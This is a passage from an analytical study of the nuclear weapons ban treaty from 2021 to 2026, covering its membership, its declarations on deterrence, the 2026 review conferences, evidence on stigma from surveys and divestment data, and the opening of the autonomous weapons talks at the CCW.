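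A related objection is that the treaty puts pressure only on open societies. Campaigners can collect signatures in Amsterdam or London, but not in Pyongyang. The United States argued bluntly in its 2020 talking points that the treaty "will not stand in Russia's or the PRC's way". Rauf answers, correctly, that democratic nuclear powers have also fought ruthless wars, but this does not address the objection. Sauer and Reveraert themselves expect a livelier debate in democracies, and the treaty's strategy depends on one. If the strategy worked only in democracies, the remaining nuclear powers would be the least accountable ones. Supporters can say that the prohibition applies to every state equally and that a ban was only meant to prepare for negotiated elimination, but the political pressure remains uneven.

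Lastly, the treaty does not set out how to verify that a nuclear power has disarmed. It leaves this to an international authority that its members have not yet designated. Brazil and Austria defended the omission by describing the treaty as the first step in a gradual process, with elimination and verification to follow. Their defense was reasonable while no nuclear power was willing to discuss the details. But Sweden and Switzerland were also worried about verification, so the objection was not only an excuse for refusing to sign.

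New Paradigms Forum's *Responding to the “Ban”* also criticizes Article 1 for preventing a nuclear power that joined from helping to remove and dismantle another country's weapons. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties allow transfers for destruction, but the nuclear ban has no such exception.

### What the effort says about the treaty

Campaigners took the resistance as proof that the treaty worked. ICAN pointed out that the United States had called a ban without the nuclear powers meaningless but had also listed the military effects it would have. Fihn said the 2020 letters showed "increasing nervousness, and maybe straightforward panic". Rauf quotes a study by the Norwegian Academy of International Law, which argued that nobody would bother to deny that a norm existed if the treaty obviously could not create one.

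That last argument is weak. A state that wants to count as a persistent objector has to object early and repeatedly, so a careful legal adviser would recommend a denial even if the risk were small. Statements and letters also take little effort, so a great power can send them about something that worries it only slightly.

Alliance discipline explains more of what the United States did. Its 2016 paper was for NATO and dealt with planning, training and joint operations. Brad Roberts, a former senior Pentagon official, warned in 2018 that the treaty would do "significant damage to the US nuclear umbrella" if allies joined. Alliance discipline could also explain the 2020 letter, even though it went to states outside the umbrella. The fiftieth ratification would turn the ban into binding law and strengthen campaigners in allied countries such as the Netherlands, which gave Washington a reason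 to delay it.

The two readings therefore differ less than they appear to. The treaty's designers had hoped to reach the nuclear powers through their allies, and American officials evidently thought this might work. But those officials were worried about losing cooperation, which is different from feeling ashamed. No nuclear power conceded in these texts that its own arsenal discredited it.

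## The treaty in force, 2021–2026

The ban treaty became binding on 22 January 2021. Its members met in Vienna in June 2022 and in New York in late 2023 and March 2025. The South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presided over their first Review Conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the members have had no warheads to dismantle. They have instead recruited other states, planned help for people harmed by nuclear explosions, and argued with governments that rely on the weapons.

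The action plan that the treaty's members adopted in Vienna, reprinted in a 2026 briefing book with the text of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, counts spreading the reasoning behind the treaty as recruitment, along with collecting signatures. The aim is to "maximize the authority" of the treaty's norms. Hardly any states joined in several of the years after the plan was adopted, but by this definition members could still make progress.

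### Who has joined

A government that signs the treaty signals that it intends to join, but it doesn't become a party until it ratifies. It can also accede, which combines the two steps. When the Review Conference opened, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 signatories that had not yet ratified, according to Islands Business' *Nuclear ban treaty review opens amid rising global threats* (2026). That is 101 of the 197 states that could join. Official totals can mislead because the two counts overlap. In 2025, members announced "94 signatories and 73 States Parties", but most of those parties had also signed.

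Ghana ratified the treaty and Kyrgyzstan signed it on 26 September 2025, which meant that more than half of the world's states had signed, ratified or acceded to it (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold*, 2025). Tonga later became the hundredth to do so (The Simons Foundation, *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*).

The treaty gained 51 parties in the three years or so before it took effect and 24 in the nearly six years after. Three states ratified or acceded in 2017, 16 in 2018, 15 in 2019 and 17 in 2020. The yearly figures from 2021 to 2025 were 8, 9, 1, 4 and 1, and Tonga was the only new party in 2026 before the Review Conference opened. Colombia, Djibouti, Mozambique and Zimbabwe were reportedly close to ratifying at the end of 2025, but none did so before the conference.

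Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) is more hopeful. It finds that the ban treaty has fewer parties than the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention had at the same age, but has lately been growing along a similar path. However, this comparison makes the ban treaty look stronger than it is, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to both older treaties from the day they took effect.

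Support also varies greatly by region. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor sorts states that have not signed by their latest UN vote on the treaty. These are its figures for the end of 2025, before Tonga joined.

| Region | Parties | Signatories only | Other supporters | Undecided | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | 15 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Americas | 26 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Asia | 14 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 7 |
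| Europe | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| Oceania | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The treaty is strongest in Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Every African state supports it, but only a third have become parties. Brazil, which co-sponsored the resolution that started the negotiations, signed on the first day but still has not ratified it.

Support for the treaty is weakest in Europe, where the only parties are Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See. The region accounts for three-quarters of the world's opposition to the treaty. Norway, which hosted the first humanitarian conference, now votes against it. So does Sweden, which voted to adopt it in 2017 and has since joined NATO.

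At the end of 2025, 66 supporters had yet to become parties, and none of them was an umbrella state. The treaty could therefore nearly double its membership without any government giving up nuclear protection. More members would make the norm look more widely accepted but would not bring the treaty much closer to affecting nuclear arsenals.

### From the weapons to the doctrine

The treaty itself prohibits weapons and actions. In their declarations, members have increasingly criticised the doctrine of nuclear deterrence.

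In 2022 the treaty's members said they aimed to stigmatize nuclear weapons. They called deterrence a "fallacy", but only in a short passage of a declaration that was mainly about humanitarian harm and the treaty's entry into force. At their 2023 meeting they attacked the doctrine at length. They complained that efforts to defend it gave "false credence to the value of nuclear weapons for national security" and encouraged other states to want the bomb. They also rejected "any notion of so-called 'responsible' behaviour" with nuclear weapons, a term Britain had used for its own conduct, and asked Austria to coordinate a study that would "challenge the security paradigm based on nuclear deterrence".

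The 2025 declaration relied more on the language of security. Members said that deterrence was "posited on the very existence of nuclear risk" and that every state therefore had an "urgent security interest" in eliminating the weapons. The declaration did not contain the word "stigmatize", which had appeared in both earlier declarations, but members reaffirmed those declarations as a whole.

In 2026 the treaty's states parties rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", whereas in 2022 they had named only "doctrines". They also called nuclear weapons "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) writes in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* that they counted talk that makes proliferation seem normal among the alarming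 trends of the time.

Shifting the target to deterrence makes sense for a campaign of stigma. Nuclear powers justify their weapons by saying that deterrence preserves the peace, so campaigners who want to make possession shameful have to discredit that claim. Criticising the doctrine also reaches the 33 umbrella states, which rely on their allies' nuclear weapons. And an argument about security may persuade defence ministries that already agreed nuclear war would be terrible but did not change their policies.

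It also gives the campaign a harder case to make. Survivors' testimony can't settle whether deterrence has prevented wars, because that is a question about events that did not happen. Members also claimed both that deterrence is a fallacy, which implies it does not work, and that it depends on risk. These claims are hard to reconcile, and many defenders of deterrence would accept the second, since a threat that carried no risk would frighten nobody. They think the risk is worth running, and members still have to show that a world without nuclear weapons would be safer for a country like Poland or South Korea.

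### "Any and all" nuclear threats

Three days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin ordered its nuclear forces onto higher alert. When the treaty's members met in Vienna four months later, they condemned "any and all nuclear threats, whether they be explicit or implicit", whatever the circumstances. They did so again in 2023 and 2025. None of these condemnations named Russia. The three declarations mention it only once, in 2025, when the members asked Moscow and Washington to replace New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals. New START expired in February 2026 (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026) and has no successor.

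There was a good argument for the general wording. The ban applies equally to every state, and the word "implicit" covers American, British and French deterrence too. If members had condemned only Russia, they could have seemed to accept that other governments' quieter threats were responsible behavior. They wanted to abolish the distinction between responsible and irresponsible nuclear threats.

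They probably also worried that a declaration against Russia might split the parties, which include Kazakhstan, a Russian military ally, as well as Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Even an offender can agree to general wording. In 2023 the parties welcomed a statement by the Group of 20, which includes Russia, that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible".

The case against condemning nuclear threats without naming Russia begins with the treaty's purpose, which is to stigmatize. If a weapon has no reputation to lose, as Sauer and Reveraert argued, neither does a threat, and members hadn't named the government whose reputation was at stake. Their general condemnation also treated very different conduct alike. Britain's submarines on patrol carry a standing threat, but Russia was making threats while it invaded a neighbour that had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil.

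The omission was likely to hurt the treaty most in Europe, where it most needed support. European governments were willing to name Russia. The European Union's representative accused Moscow of nuclear threats at the NPT conference in May 2026, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Supporters of other humanitarian treaties have also criticized countries by name. For example, 47 countries condemned Lithuania for leaving the cluster munitions convention.

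Members could have condemned all nuclear threats and then named Russia's as the most serious recent example. They stated only the general rule, which kept the norm consistent but gave up much of its power to stigmatize.

It is also unclear what the members count as a threat. The Monitor noted aggressive nuclear rhetoric in 2025 but found no case that broke the treaty's ban on threats. All nine nuclear-armed states practised deterrence that year, so the Monitor evidently does not treat deterrence alone as a violation. The members' phrase "explicit or implicit" suggests a stricter standard.

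### Why the umbrella states stopped coming

The treaty allows any state to attend its meetings as an observer, so an umbrella state could show interest without accepting any of the prohibitions. Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, which all host American nuclear bombs, attended the 2022 meeting in Vienna, as did Norway and Australia. All but the Netherlands attended again in 2023.

None of the 31 umbrella states that vote against the treaty attended its meeting in March 2025. The Monitor links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe. The war in Ukraine can't be the whole reason, because it was already under way when four NATO members went to the Vienna meeting. But by 2025 European governments were also less sure of American protection, and attending a meeting that called deterrence a fallacy would have made them look less committed to deterrence, both to Washington and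 to Moscow.

Japan has never observed a meeting. According to the Arms Control Association, it stayed away in 2025 despite strong pressure at home after the survivors' organisation Nihon Hidankyo won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. Australia, which abstains on the treaty at the UN, is the exception among American allies. Its observer at the 2026 conference was the deputy speaker of its lower house, according to a headline in Kawasaki's newsletter.

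The absence of allied observers set back the strategy of reaching the nuclear powers through their allies, because those observers had been the allied governments most willing to listen. Only 55 of the 73 parties took part in the 2025 meeting, along with 31 observers, so about a quarter of the treaty's own members were absent too.

### Two review conferences in 2026

The Review Conference ended on 4 December after adopting a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Mabhongo had told delegates that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons forever without their ever being used "defies credibility". Melissa Parke, who now leads ICAN, said there was "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability".

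The main practical result was an agreement to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. Members put off deciding on a trust fund to pay for such help over the longer term. They first agreed in 2022 to study a fund. In 2023 they said their next meeting should examine setting one up "as a priority", and in 2025 they were still discussing whether it was feasible.

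The delay is understandable because the states that carried out the tests have not joined, so the fund would depend mostly on contributions from countries that did none of the damage. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, which lead the members' work on the subject, were test sites. During the conference, ICAN reported that France's National Assembly had voted to expand support for survivors of French tests in Algeria and Polynesia. The vote was a reminder that states that carried out tests could also pay, though nothing indicates that the conference influenced it.

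The NPT's members had held their own Review Conference in New York that spring and, for the third conference in a row, failed to agree on anything of substance. The immediate dispute was over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward.

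By then the draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight and lost most of its stronger language on disarmament. The United Nations account lists what negotiators removed or weakened:

- the urgency of disarmament, and criticism of governments that were modernising or expanding their arsenals
- the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely
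- references to no first use and a successor to New START
- concern about nuclear sharing and extended deterrence
- human control over nuclear weapons, which the ban treaty's members had demanded in 2025 because of advances in AI

Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. But most states defended the passage supporting the ban on nuclear tests, and the United States failed to remove it. The final draft also still mentioned the TPNW, yet the American delegate said Washington had been ready to accept the text. In 2018 the United States had joined the other four powers in denying that the treaty set any new standard. The mention was far from an endorsement, but American diplomats evidently did not think it was reason enough to reject the draft.

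The NPT's last three review conferences broke down over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation, and Iran. None of these disputes was about the ban, which weakens the old complaint that the ban would wreck the NPT.

The ban treaty's members could reach consensus in December partly because none of them had to give up a weapon. The nuclear powers took part in the NPT negotiations in May and used the talks to protect their weapons. If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the NPT's members would probably have adopted a document that asked the nuclear powers for little more than "constructive dialogue".

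## Evidence on whether the stigma has taken hold

The ban treaty's members already agree about nuclear weapons, but a stigma also has to work on people who did not agree at the start. It could do so at four levels. People outside the movement might use the label and think it wrong to own nuclear weapons as well as to use them. Governments that own or rely on the weapons might feel bound to answer the accusation. Those who help these governments, such as allies that host bombs or banks that lend to the manufacturers, might stop helping. A nuclear-armed state might change its policy by building fewer weapons or giving them up.

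A campaign can do well at the easier levels without reaching the last. The treaty was adopted in 2017 and took effect in 2021, so it cannot have started anything that was already under way before 2017.

### Do people outside the movement use the label?

Surveys have found that majorities in both the United States and Japan favour joining the treaty. But when people hear their government's objections, support falls sharply in the United States and hardly changes in Japan.

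The American evidence comes from a survey of 1,219 people in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022). The control group read no criticism of the treaty, and everyone else read one of four negative messages. Three were objections of the kind US officials make, and the fourth was about opposition within the respondent's own group.

| Message | Change in support for joining |
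|---|---|
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 percentage points |
| The country needs the weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
| People in your group oppose it | −10.4 |
| The treaty would undermine the NPT | −8.4 |

Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and got the same results. In the control group, 72 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men wanted to join the treaty, so either of the two strongest messages brought support down to about half of respondents. Women's support fell further than men's, with the security argument cutting it by 27.6 points, compared with 7.5 for men. The standard errors are about 4.5 points, which makes the effect of the NPT argument the least certain of the four.

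Herzog and colleagues report that none of the messages did much to change Americans' existing opposition to nuclear arms. Many Americans evidently dislike the weapons, but a single paragraph can persuade them to stop supporting this treaty. That looks more like the old taboo on using nuclear weapons than a new stigma on possessing them.

*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports a parallel experiment with 1,333 people in August 2019. Of the 260 who read no criticism, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join the treaty and 17.7 per cent did not. The other groups read that the treaty might weaken American protection, that it lacked verification, that it might damage the NPT, or that 74 per cent of people who answered like them opposed it. The last claim was false, and the researchers told respondents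 so afterwards. Support stayed between 72 and 75 per cent in every group. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a shift of a few points, but not a fall as large as the American one.

The level of support is less certain than its firmness. The survey opened on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki. A poll by the broadcaster NHK that year found 65.9 per cent in favour. In February 2025 ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, surveyed 2,000 people and found about half in favour. But that survey let people answer "neither agree nor disagree", so the lower figure doesn't prove that support has fallen.

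The treaty gave Japanese opponents of nuclear weapons something specific to demand, but it did little to create their opposition. Japanese opinion had been strongly anti-nuclear for decades before 2017. Even after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, 80 per cent of the public wanted to keep Japan's policy of not having or making nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country.

In the Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear bombs, public support for joining the treaty depended on what other countries did. In September 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the polling company Kieskompas asked 1,603 Dutch adults to rate several options separately. Only 13 per cent thought the country should never join, and 48 per cent thought it should join whatever others did. The most popular option, with 59 per cent, was to join only when all the nuclear-weapon states joined. But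 the campaign needs host states to join first to put pressure on the nuclear powers. Among people aged 30 or younger, 59 per cent were willing to go first, while 67 per cent of those who voted for the governing parties were not.

### Do governments feel bound to answer?

The nuclear powers answered the treaty with joint statements and letters, though mostly to deny that it had any authority over them. Allied governments with anti-nuclear publics have found the treaty harder to dismiss. When Japan stayed away from the members' meeting in March 2025, its government said it had seriously considered observing, according to APLN's *Hibakusha's Call*.

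Legislators in allied states have continued to raise the question of joining the treaty but have not settled it. The Dutch parliament has asked its government several times to explore ways of joining. In 2021 the survivors' organisation Nihon Hidankyo wrote to all 703 members of Japan's parliament, and Higuchi (2021) reported that 175 supported joining. That was nearly 80 per cent of those who replied but only a quarter of the parliament. Most respondents belonged to opposition parties, and the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, did not reply.

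These governments owe their voters an explanation, which is some success for the treaty. Elsewhere in Europe the embarrassment seems to be fading. Poland's president repeatedly asked in public for American nuclear weapons, a request he would have made privately if he had expected it to discredit him. Britain announced that it would buy jets able to carry them. By June 2025 European leaders were openly discussing adding more nuclear weapons and sharing them more widely, as Don't Bank on the Bomb complained in *Dropping nuclear weapons exclusions because we live in uncertain times*.

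### Have investors withdrawn?

Investment data provide the longest record of whether helpers are withdrawing. Since 2013 the Don't Bank on the Bomb project, run by PAX with ICAN, has counted the banks, insurers and pension funds with large stakes in the companies that build nuclear weapons. The figures below come from PAX's *Financial sector invests over 402 billion US dollars in nuclear weapons producers* (2014), Best of the Left's *Divest from nuclear weapons producers via DontBankonBomb*, PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb (2018)*, Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, and PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race* (2026).

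| Edition | Institutions | Companies covered | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 411 | 28 | $402 billion |
| 2016 | 390 | 27 | $498 billion |
| 2018 | 329 | 20 | $525 billion |
| 2025 | 260 | 24 | About $780 billion |
| 2026 | 301 | 25 | About $1 trillion |

The number of investors fell by more than a third between 2014 and 2025, while the amount of money roughly doubled. Factors other than investors' decisions could contribute to both trends. The list of companies shrank from 27 to 20 between 2016 and 2018, which would reduce the number of investors even if nobody sold a share, and rising share prices increase the totals without any new investment. The project also counts only holdings of at least 0.5 per cent of a company's shares or bonds. According to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Who invests?*, a threshold of 0.1 per cent would have produced a list of nearly 3,000 institutions.

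The campaign points out that the number of investors fell by a quarter between the treaty's entry into force and the 2025 edition. But the decline had started before the treaty, though the treaty may have sped it up. In 2014, three years before the treaty was adopted, *Don't Bank on the Bomb* already reported that more institutions "recognise the stigma" and had adopted policies against these investments. Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction* gives 35 institutions with such policies in 2014 and 109 in the campaign's 2023 survey.

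The best evidence that stigma influenced investors comes from people who wanted less of it. Bruegel's *Sustainability rules are not a block on EU defence financing* (2025), an analysis by a Brussels think tank, found that many banks and funds avoided makers of nuclear weapons because they feared for their reputations, even though EU law did not require them to. Of the 27 EU banks in a leading share index, 24 refused to finance companies involved in "controversial weapons", and most of those policies covered nuclear weapons. Among funds that EU rules classify as fully sustainable, 28 per cent had zero tolerance for nuclear weapons work, compared with 4 per cent of funds that made no claim to be sustainable.

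Bruegel also reports that the finance industry still typically doesn't count nuclear weapons as controversial weapons, even though a treaty now bans them. EU rules define controversial weapons as "those referred to in international treaties and conventions", among other sources, which the industry takes to include landmines and cluster munitions.

### Norway, ABP and KBC

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, is the campaign's most famous example. Its exclusion list includes Airbus, Boeing, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. But Norway adopted the rule behind these exclusions about 20 years ago, so the treaty cannot have caused it.

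Two other cases fit the treaty's timing better. In 2018 the Belgian bank KBC promised to exclude all producers of nuclear weapons, and ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, ended its investments in them, according to CND Salisbury's *Don't Bank on the Bomb is winning*. Both acted within 18 months of the treaty's adoption, but campaigners had already opposed such investments for years. The treaty probably helped, though the dates alone don't show how much was due to it rather than to the earlier campaign.

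ABP's policy has since come under pressure. The Dutch defence minister Kajsa Ollongren accused the country's pension funds of being "part of the problem" because they invested too little in defence. ImpactAlpha's *European pension funds said 'no' to defense investments* reports that most funds still refuse to invest in makers of parts for nuclear weapons.

Norway may be about to reverse its policy and let its oil fund invest in Western companies that make nuclear weapons. A commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, recommended the change on 15 October 2026, according to Wergeland and Lydersen's *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (2026). *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), from Norway's News in English, called critics' reaction "swift and furious". The finance ministry had asked the commission to consider the "dilemma" that Norway buys fighter jets from Lockheed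 Martin and frigates from BAE Systems but will not own their shares. The politician Hans Andreas Limi told reporters, "We can dislike nuclear weapons but it is a part of NATO's strategy". According to the news site bbc.bm, the minority government would have enough votes to change the rule.

ICAN (2026) had told the commission that a country can buy from a company without also seeking to profit from it. It also said that other investors consult Norway's guidelines when they write their own. If so, a reversal would have effects well beyond Norway.

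### The reversals since 2025

Several European investors have already loosened their rules.

- Allianz Global Investors, a German asset manager, let its sustainable funds invest in nuclear weapons activities that fall within the NPT, according to Withers (2025), in *Allianz Global Investors Scraps Nuclear, Military Exclusions to Back Europe Rearmament*.
- DWS, another German manager, made the same change for some funds but kept the exclusion for those it markets as ethical, as Morningstar's *How ESG Funds Learned to Love Weapons* explains.
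- The Swedish bank SEB now accepts nuclear weapons companies with headquarters in NATO countries.
- PFA, Denmark's largest pension fund, used to be in the campaign's "Hall of Fame". It now accepts companies that work on American, British and French nuclear weapons.
- AkademikerPension, also Danish, stopped excluding European arms makers over their links to nuclear weapons.

*$125B Danish Pension Removes Defense Stocks From Blacklist*, in Chief Investment Officer, quotes PFA's head of responsible investing, Rasmus Bessing, as saying the world had "changed significantly since Russia's invasion of Ukraine". Profit gave investors another reason to hold defence stocks. PFA says its defence holdings returned 371 per cent over 34 months, compared with 38 per cent for a broad world index, according to IPE.

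In the April 2026 edition, the number of investors rose for the first time in years. The list of companies had grown by only one since the previous edition, so the method is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Malay Mail (2026) reported that Susi Snyder of ICAN called the investors' strategy "short term and risky". Many institutions kept their exclusions, but the ones that changed their minds were the kind the campaign had hoped to rely on.

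Even at its peak, divestment did not visibly slow the production of nuclear weapons. PAX and ICAN report that Honeywell International holds nuclear weapons contracts potentially worth at least $75 billion, General Dynamics at least $28 billion and Northrop Grumman at least $16 billion. When arms companies complained in 2024 that ethical investors were depriving them of capital, Don't Bank on the Bomb pointed to the industry's record profits. This was a good reply, but it also implies that the exclusions did the companies little financial harm.

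Textron and Orbital ATK stopped working on cluster munitions after pressure from investors. Those companies could drop a minor product and keep their main customer, whereas a company that refused nuclear work would turn down some of the largest contracts its government offers.

### What has happened to the arsenals

No nuclear-armed state has given up its weapons or joined the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in its 2025 yearbook that the world had about 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, down from about 13,080 in January 2021, when the treaty took effect. But the decline came from dismantling retired warheads. The number in military stockpiles and available for use barely changed, going from about 9,620 to 9,614. China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads to at least 600 over the same four years.

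New START, the treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Muñoz writes that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in their arsenals.

The treaty did not cause the growth and modernisation of nuclear arsenals. Most modernisation programmes began before 2017, and Russia's war and China's build-up would have put pressure on the other nuclear powers in any case. The arsenals might have grown faster without the ban, but no government has said that it built fewer weapons because of the treaty.

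Overall, the label has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. It has spread among people who already disliked nuclear weapons, and some allied governments have to respond to it. A minority of investors withdrew, but several later came back.

### Does stigma work only on democracies?

One explanation is that shame affects a government only if voters, journalists and campaigners put pressure on it. Nearly all the evidence comes from democracies, which fits this explanation in one respect. Nobody can poll North Koreans about the treaty, and a Dutch pension fund has no shares to sell in Russia's state weapons complex. The companies on the 2026 list work for the United States, Britain, France, India and China, so divestment puts no pressure on the other four nuclear-armed states.

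However, the democratic nuclear powers haven't shown more restraint than the others, which suggests that democracy isn't the main condition. Britain raised its warhead limit, and the United States, Britain and France said they would never sign the treaty. Considine calls liberal democracies "potentially more susceptible" to this kind of pressure but notes that they contested the treaty loudly, while China was less hostile in public.

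Democracy also gives governments a way to resist the campaign. The American experiment suggests that a short official argument can eliminate most of the majority in favor of joining the treaty. Voters who fear Russia can also push their politicians towards nuclear weapons. Norway is a very open society and financed much of the early campaign, but its parliament may now let the country's oil fund buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons.

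Democracy seems to determine whether a stigma is debated publicly, while other factors determine whether the government changes its policy. Japan and the United States are both democracies, yet their publics reacted very differently to the same kinds of argument. Japan's memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki explains this difference better than its political system does.

### Was the challenge too timid?

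Considine, who observed the last round of negotiations in 2017, blames the treaty's approach. She concluded that supporters had attacked the weapons but not the arguments that make owning them legitimate. One of those arguments is that the NPT permits five states to have them. In 2016, Russia told the General Assembly that the NPT made the five powers' arsenals "legitimate weapons". Another argument is that a sovereign state may do whatever its survival requires.

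Her evidence includes two disputes over wording. An early draft said the ban would not affect members' rights and obligations under the NPT. Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and others objected that this might place the NPT above the new treaty. The final text protects members' earlier obligations only where they are consistent with the ban. Austria, Brazil and South Africa fought to keep that condition, but also insisted that the two treaties complemented each other. The preamble calls the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation. In Considine's view, such statements renew the authority of the treaty that protects the five.

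The other dispute was over the "supreme interests" clause on withdrawal. Palestine's delegates pointed out that nuclear-armed states use similar language to justify their arsenals. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties contain no such wording. Egypt, Iran and Sweden defended the clause as a matter of sovereignty. Their defense implied that a state might be right to want nuclear weapons in some emergency.

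Recent decisions by investors support her argument. Allianz and DWS accepted nuclear weapons work only within the NPT, and so adopted the distinction between rightful and wrongful owners that the ban was supposed to abolish.

The survey experiments suggest that the NPT is not the main obstacle. If it were, warning people that the ban would damage the NPT should have been effective, but that warning had the smallest effect of the four messages in the United States and no measurable effect in Japan. However, Considine is writing mainly about governments and institutions, which care more about the NPT than most voters do.

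Timing is a bigger difficulty. The war in Ukraine can explain why the trend reversed, but the NPT can't, because it protected the five powers just as much when investors were leaving as when they returned. Considine's argument is better at explaining how investors justified the change once they wanted to make it.

Considine's remedy has not had a real test. Since 2023 the treaty's members have attacked deterrence more boldly, but they have made no visible gains among umbrella states. The members have not stopped endorsing the NPT, boycotted its meetings or disrupted a review conference, which are among the steps she discusses. Such steps would be risky for them, because the NPT also forbids their neighbours to build nuclear weapons.

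### How long should a norm take?

Supporters can reply that nine years is too short to judge. The taboo on using nuclear weapons took well over a decade to emerge, and the strongest state resisted it too. Campaigners add that norms exist for dangerous times, so a few investors abandoning one under pressure does not show that it has failed.

The reply is reasonable, but its supporters could use it to excuse any result unless they also say what they expect to happen. If the norm is growing slowly, setbacks in a crisis should be temporary, and each recovery should go further than the last. The investment figures do not yet contradict this. The 2026 edition lists 301 institutions, still fewer than the 329 in 2018, even though the project now covers five more companies.

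The real test of this reply would be a lasting reduction in the threat from Russia. If European investors then restored their exclusions and umbrella states returned to the treaty's meetings, the present reversal would look temporary. The reply would fail if the fear receded and neither happened, while more governments openly asked for nuclear weapons without losing standing. The strongest evidence for the reply would be a host state sending back the nuclear bombs on its territory and citing the treaty as a reason.

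## Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico in the autonomous weapons talks, 2013–2026

Campaigners and diplomats began using the methods of the nuclear ban against autonomous weapons before the ban's results were known. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that hunts for vehicles along a front line with nobody approving each strike. In April 2013, a month after the Oslo conference on nuclear weapons, a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That November the members of the CCW, the consensus forum in Geneva, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons, and they were still discussing them in 2026.

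Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico, which had all helped bring about the nuclear ban, also supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. Several people moved from one cause to the other too. Alexander Kmentt, an architect of the humanitarian initiative, directed Austria's disarmament policy when the country took up autonomous weapons. Beatrice Fihn, the former head of ICAN, founded Lex International, an advocacy group for international law. Richard Lennane, who had mocked the American delegation in Vienna in 2014, became a disarmament adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a binding treaty. Elizabeth Minor, who co-wrote the study of how ICAN borrowed from critical theory, is head of policy at Stop Killer Robots. PAX and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom worked in both coalitions.

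### Thirteen years without a treaty

The CCW is a 1980 framework agreement to which members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they decide to restrict. It has five protocols, and the newest dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Its 128 members decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

Russia has used this power most openly. In November 2018, it and a few other countries stopped the members from moving the talks to a higher level, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*. The next Review Conference, in December 2021, ended without a conclusive agreement. In March 2022, Russia blocked formal discussion among the government experts assigned to the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia*.

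A government can also use consensus to hold up a meeting before it gets to weapons, because the delegates must first agree on procedure. In November 2023 Russia objected to the presence of observers, so the members held their whole annual meeting informally and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors. Russia did much the same a year later, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). By late 2025 the members were struggling to find anyone willing to preside over the next Review Conference.

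The veto is only part of the explanation. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* blames a lack of political will and notes that governments barely agree on basic definitions. The treaty's supporters also kept choosing the CCW. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found that most states still considered it the best place for the talks in 2025. Its members include the main military powers, and a treaty would restrain far more weapons if those powers accepted it.

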